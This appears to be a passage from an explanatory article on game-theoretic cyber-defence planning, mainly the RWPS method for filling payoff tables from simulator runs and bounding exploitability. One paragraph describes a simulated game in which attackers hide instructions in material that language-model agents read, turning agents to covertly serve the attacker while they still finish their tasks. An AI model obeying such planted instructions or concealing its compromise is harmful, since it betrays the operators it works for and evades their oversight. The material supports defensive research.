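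Researchers are relaxing the assumption that the attacker sees everything. Delage and colleagues extended HSVI to zero-sum games in which both sides lack information. More recently, *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) proved that a planner can convert a game with hidden information on both sides into a one-sided game without changing the best result that one chosen player can guarantee. The conversion may not preserve the opponent's equilibrium strategies, but a defender doesn't need them. Both methods still require a full model of the game.

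### Estimating an equilibrium from simulator runs

Lanier and colleagues don't need the rules in written form, only a simulator in which attackers and defenders can play each other. Their shortcut for filling in double oracle's payoff table is called *Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling* (RWPS). "Regret" here means what a player could gain by switching policy, and the method does not use CFR. It repeats four steps:

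1. It gives each policy a numerical description, such as how the policy acts in a fixed set of test situations.
2. It trains several small neural networks on all the payoffs measured so far, and uses them to predict the missing ones.
3. It solves many slightly different versions of the table to see which policies the equilibrium tends to use. A missing pair gets a high score if the equilibrium relies on it and the networks disagree about it.
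4. It simulates the pair with the highest score, or occasionally a random pair, because the networks can't know where they are badly wrong.

The researchers tested RWPS on two cyber-defence simulators: CyGym, with six policies on each side, and the new Agentic Network Security Game, with seven. In the new game, every machine in the network is a language-model agent. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent may then work for the attacker while still finishing its normal task. The defender can audit, reset or isolate agents, but gets only noisy signals about which ones the attacker controls. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe agents to find out which ones it still controls.

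Every method started with most of the table filled in, leaving 11 missing pairs in CyGym and 13 in the new game. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one pair, while random choice without the predictions had to simulate most of the missing pairs to reach that level. In CyGym, random choice with the predictions did almost as well as RWPS, so the predictions account for most of the benefit there. The choice of pairs also mattered in the new game, where random choice with the predictions needed four pairs instead of one. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that ran extra simulations tied.

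These savings are small and were measured on small tables. The test also helped RWPS by starting with payoffs already in the table, which RWPS learns from. Lanier and colleagues found that an older search method did better at low budgets when there were no earlier payoffs to learn from.

RWPS can also give an upper limit on exploitability by assuming the best possible score for any matchup it hasn't simulated. Suppose the defender's current mixture scores 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another defensive policy scores 0.50 against an attacker policy used 80% of the time, and hasn't been tested against the one used the other 20%. It could score at most 1 there, so its average is at most 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60, and switching to it can't help. The full calculation also allows for random variation between runs and any error in solving the table.

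This limit applies only to policies in the table and only inside the simulator. To be useful on a real network, the method needs a simulator that reproduces the network's important weaknesses and a set of attackers that includes the dangerous ones. If real intruders have a technique that no simulated attacker uses, the calculated exploitability could be close to zero while the network remains open to attack.
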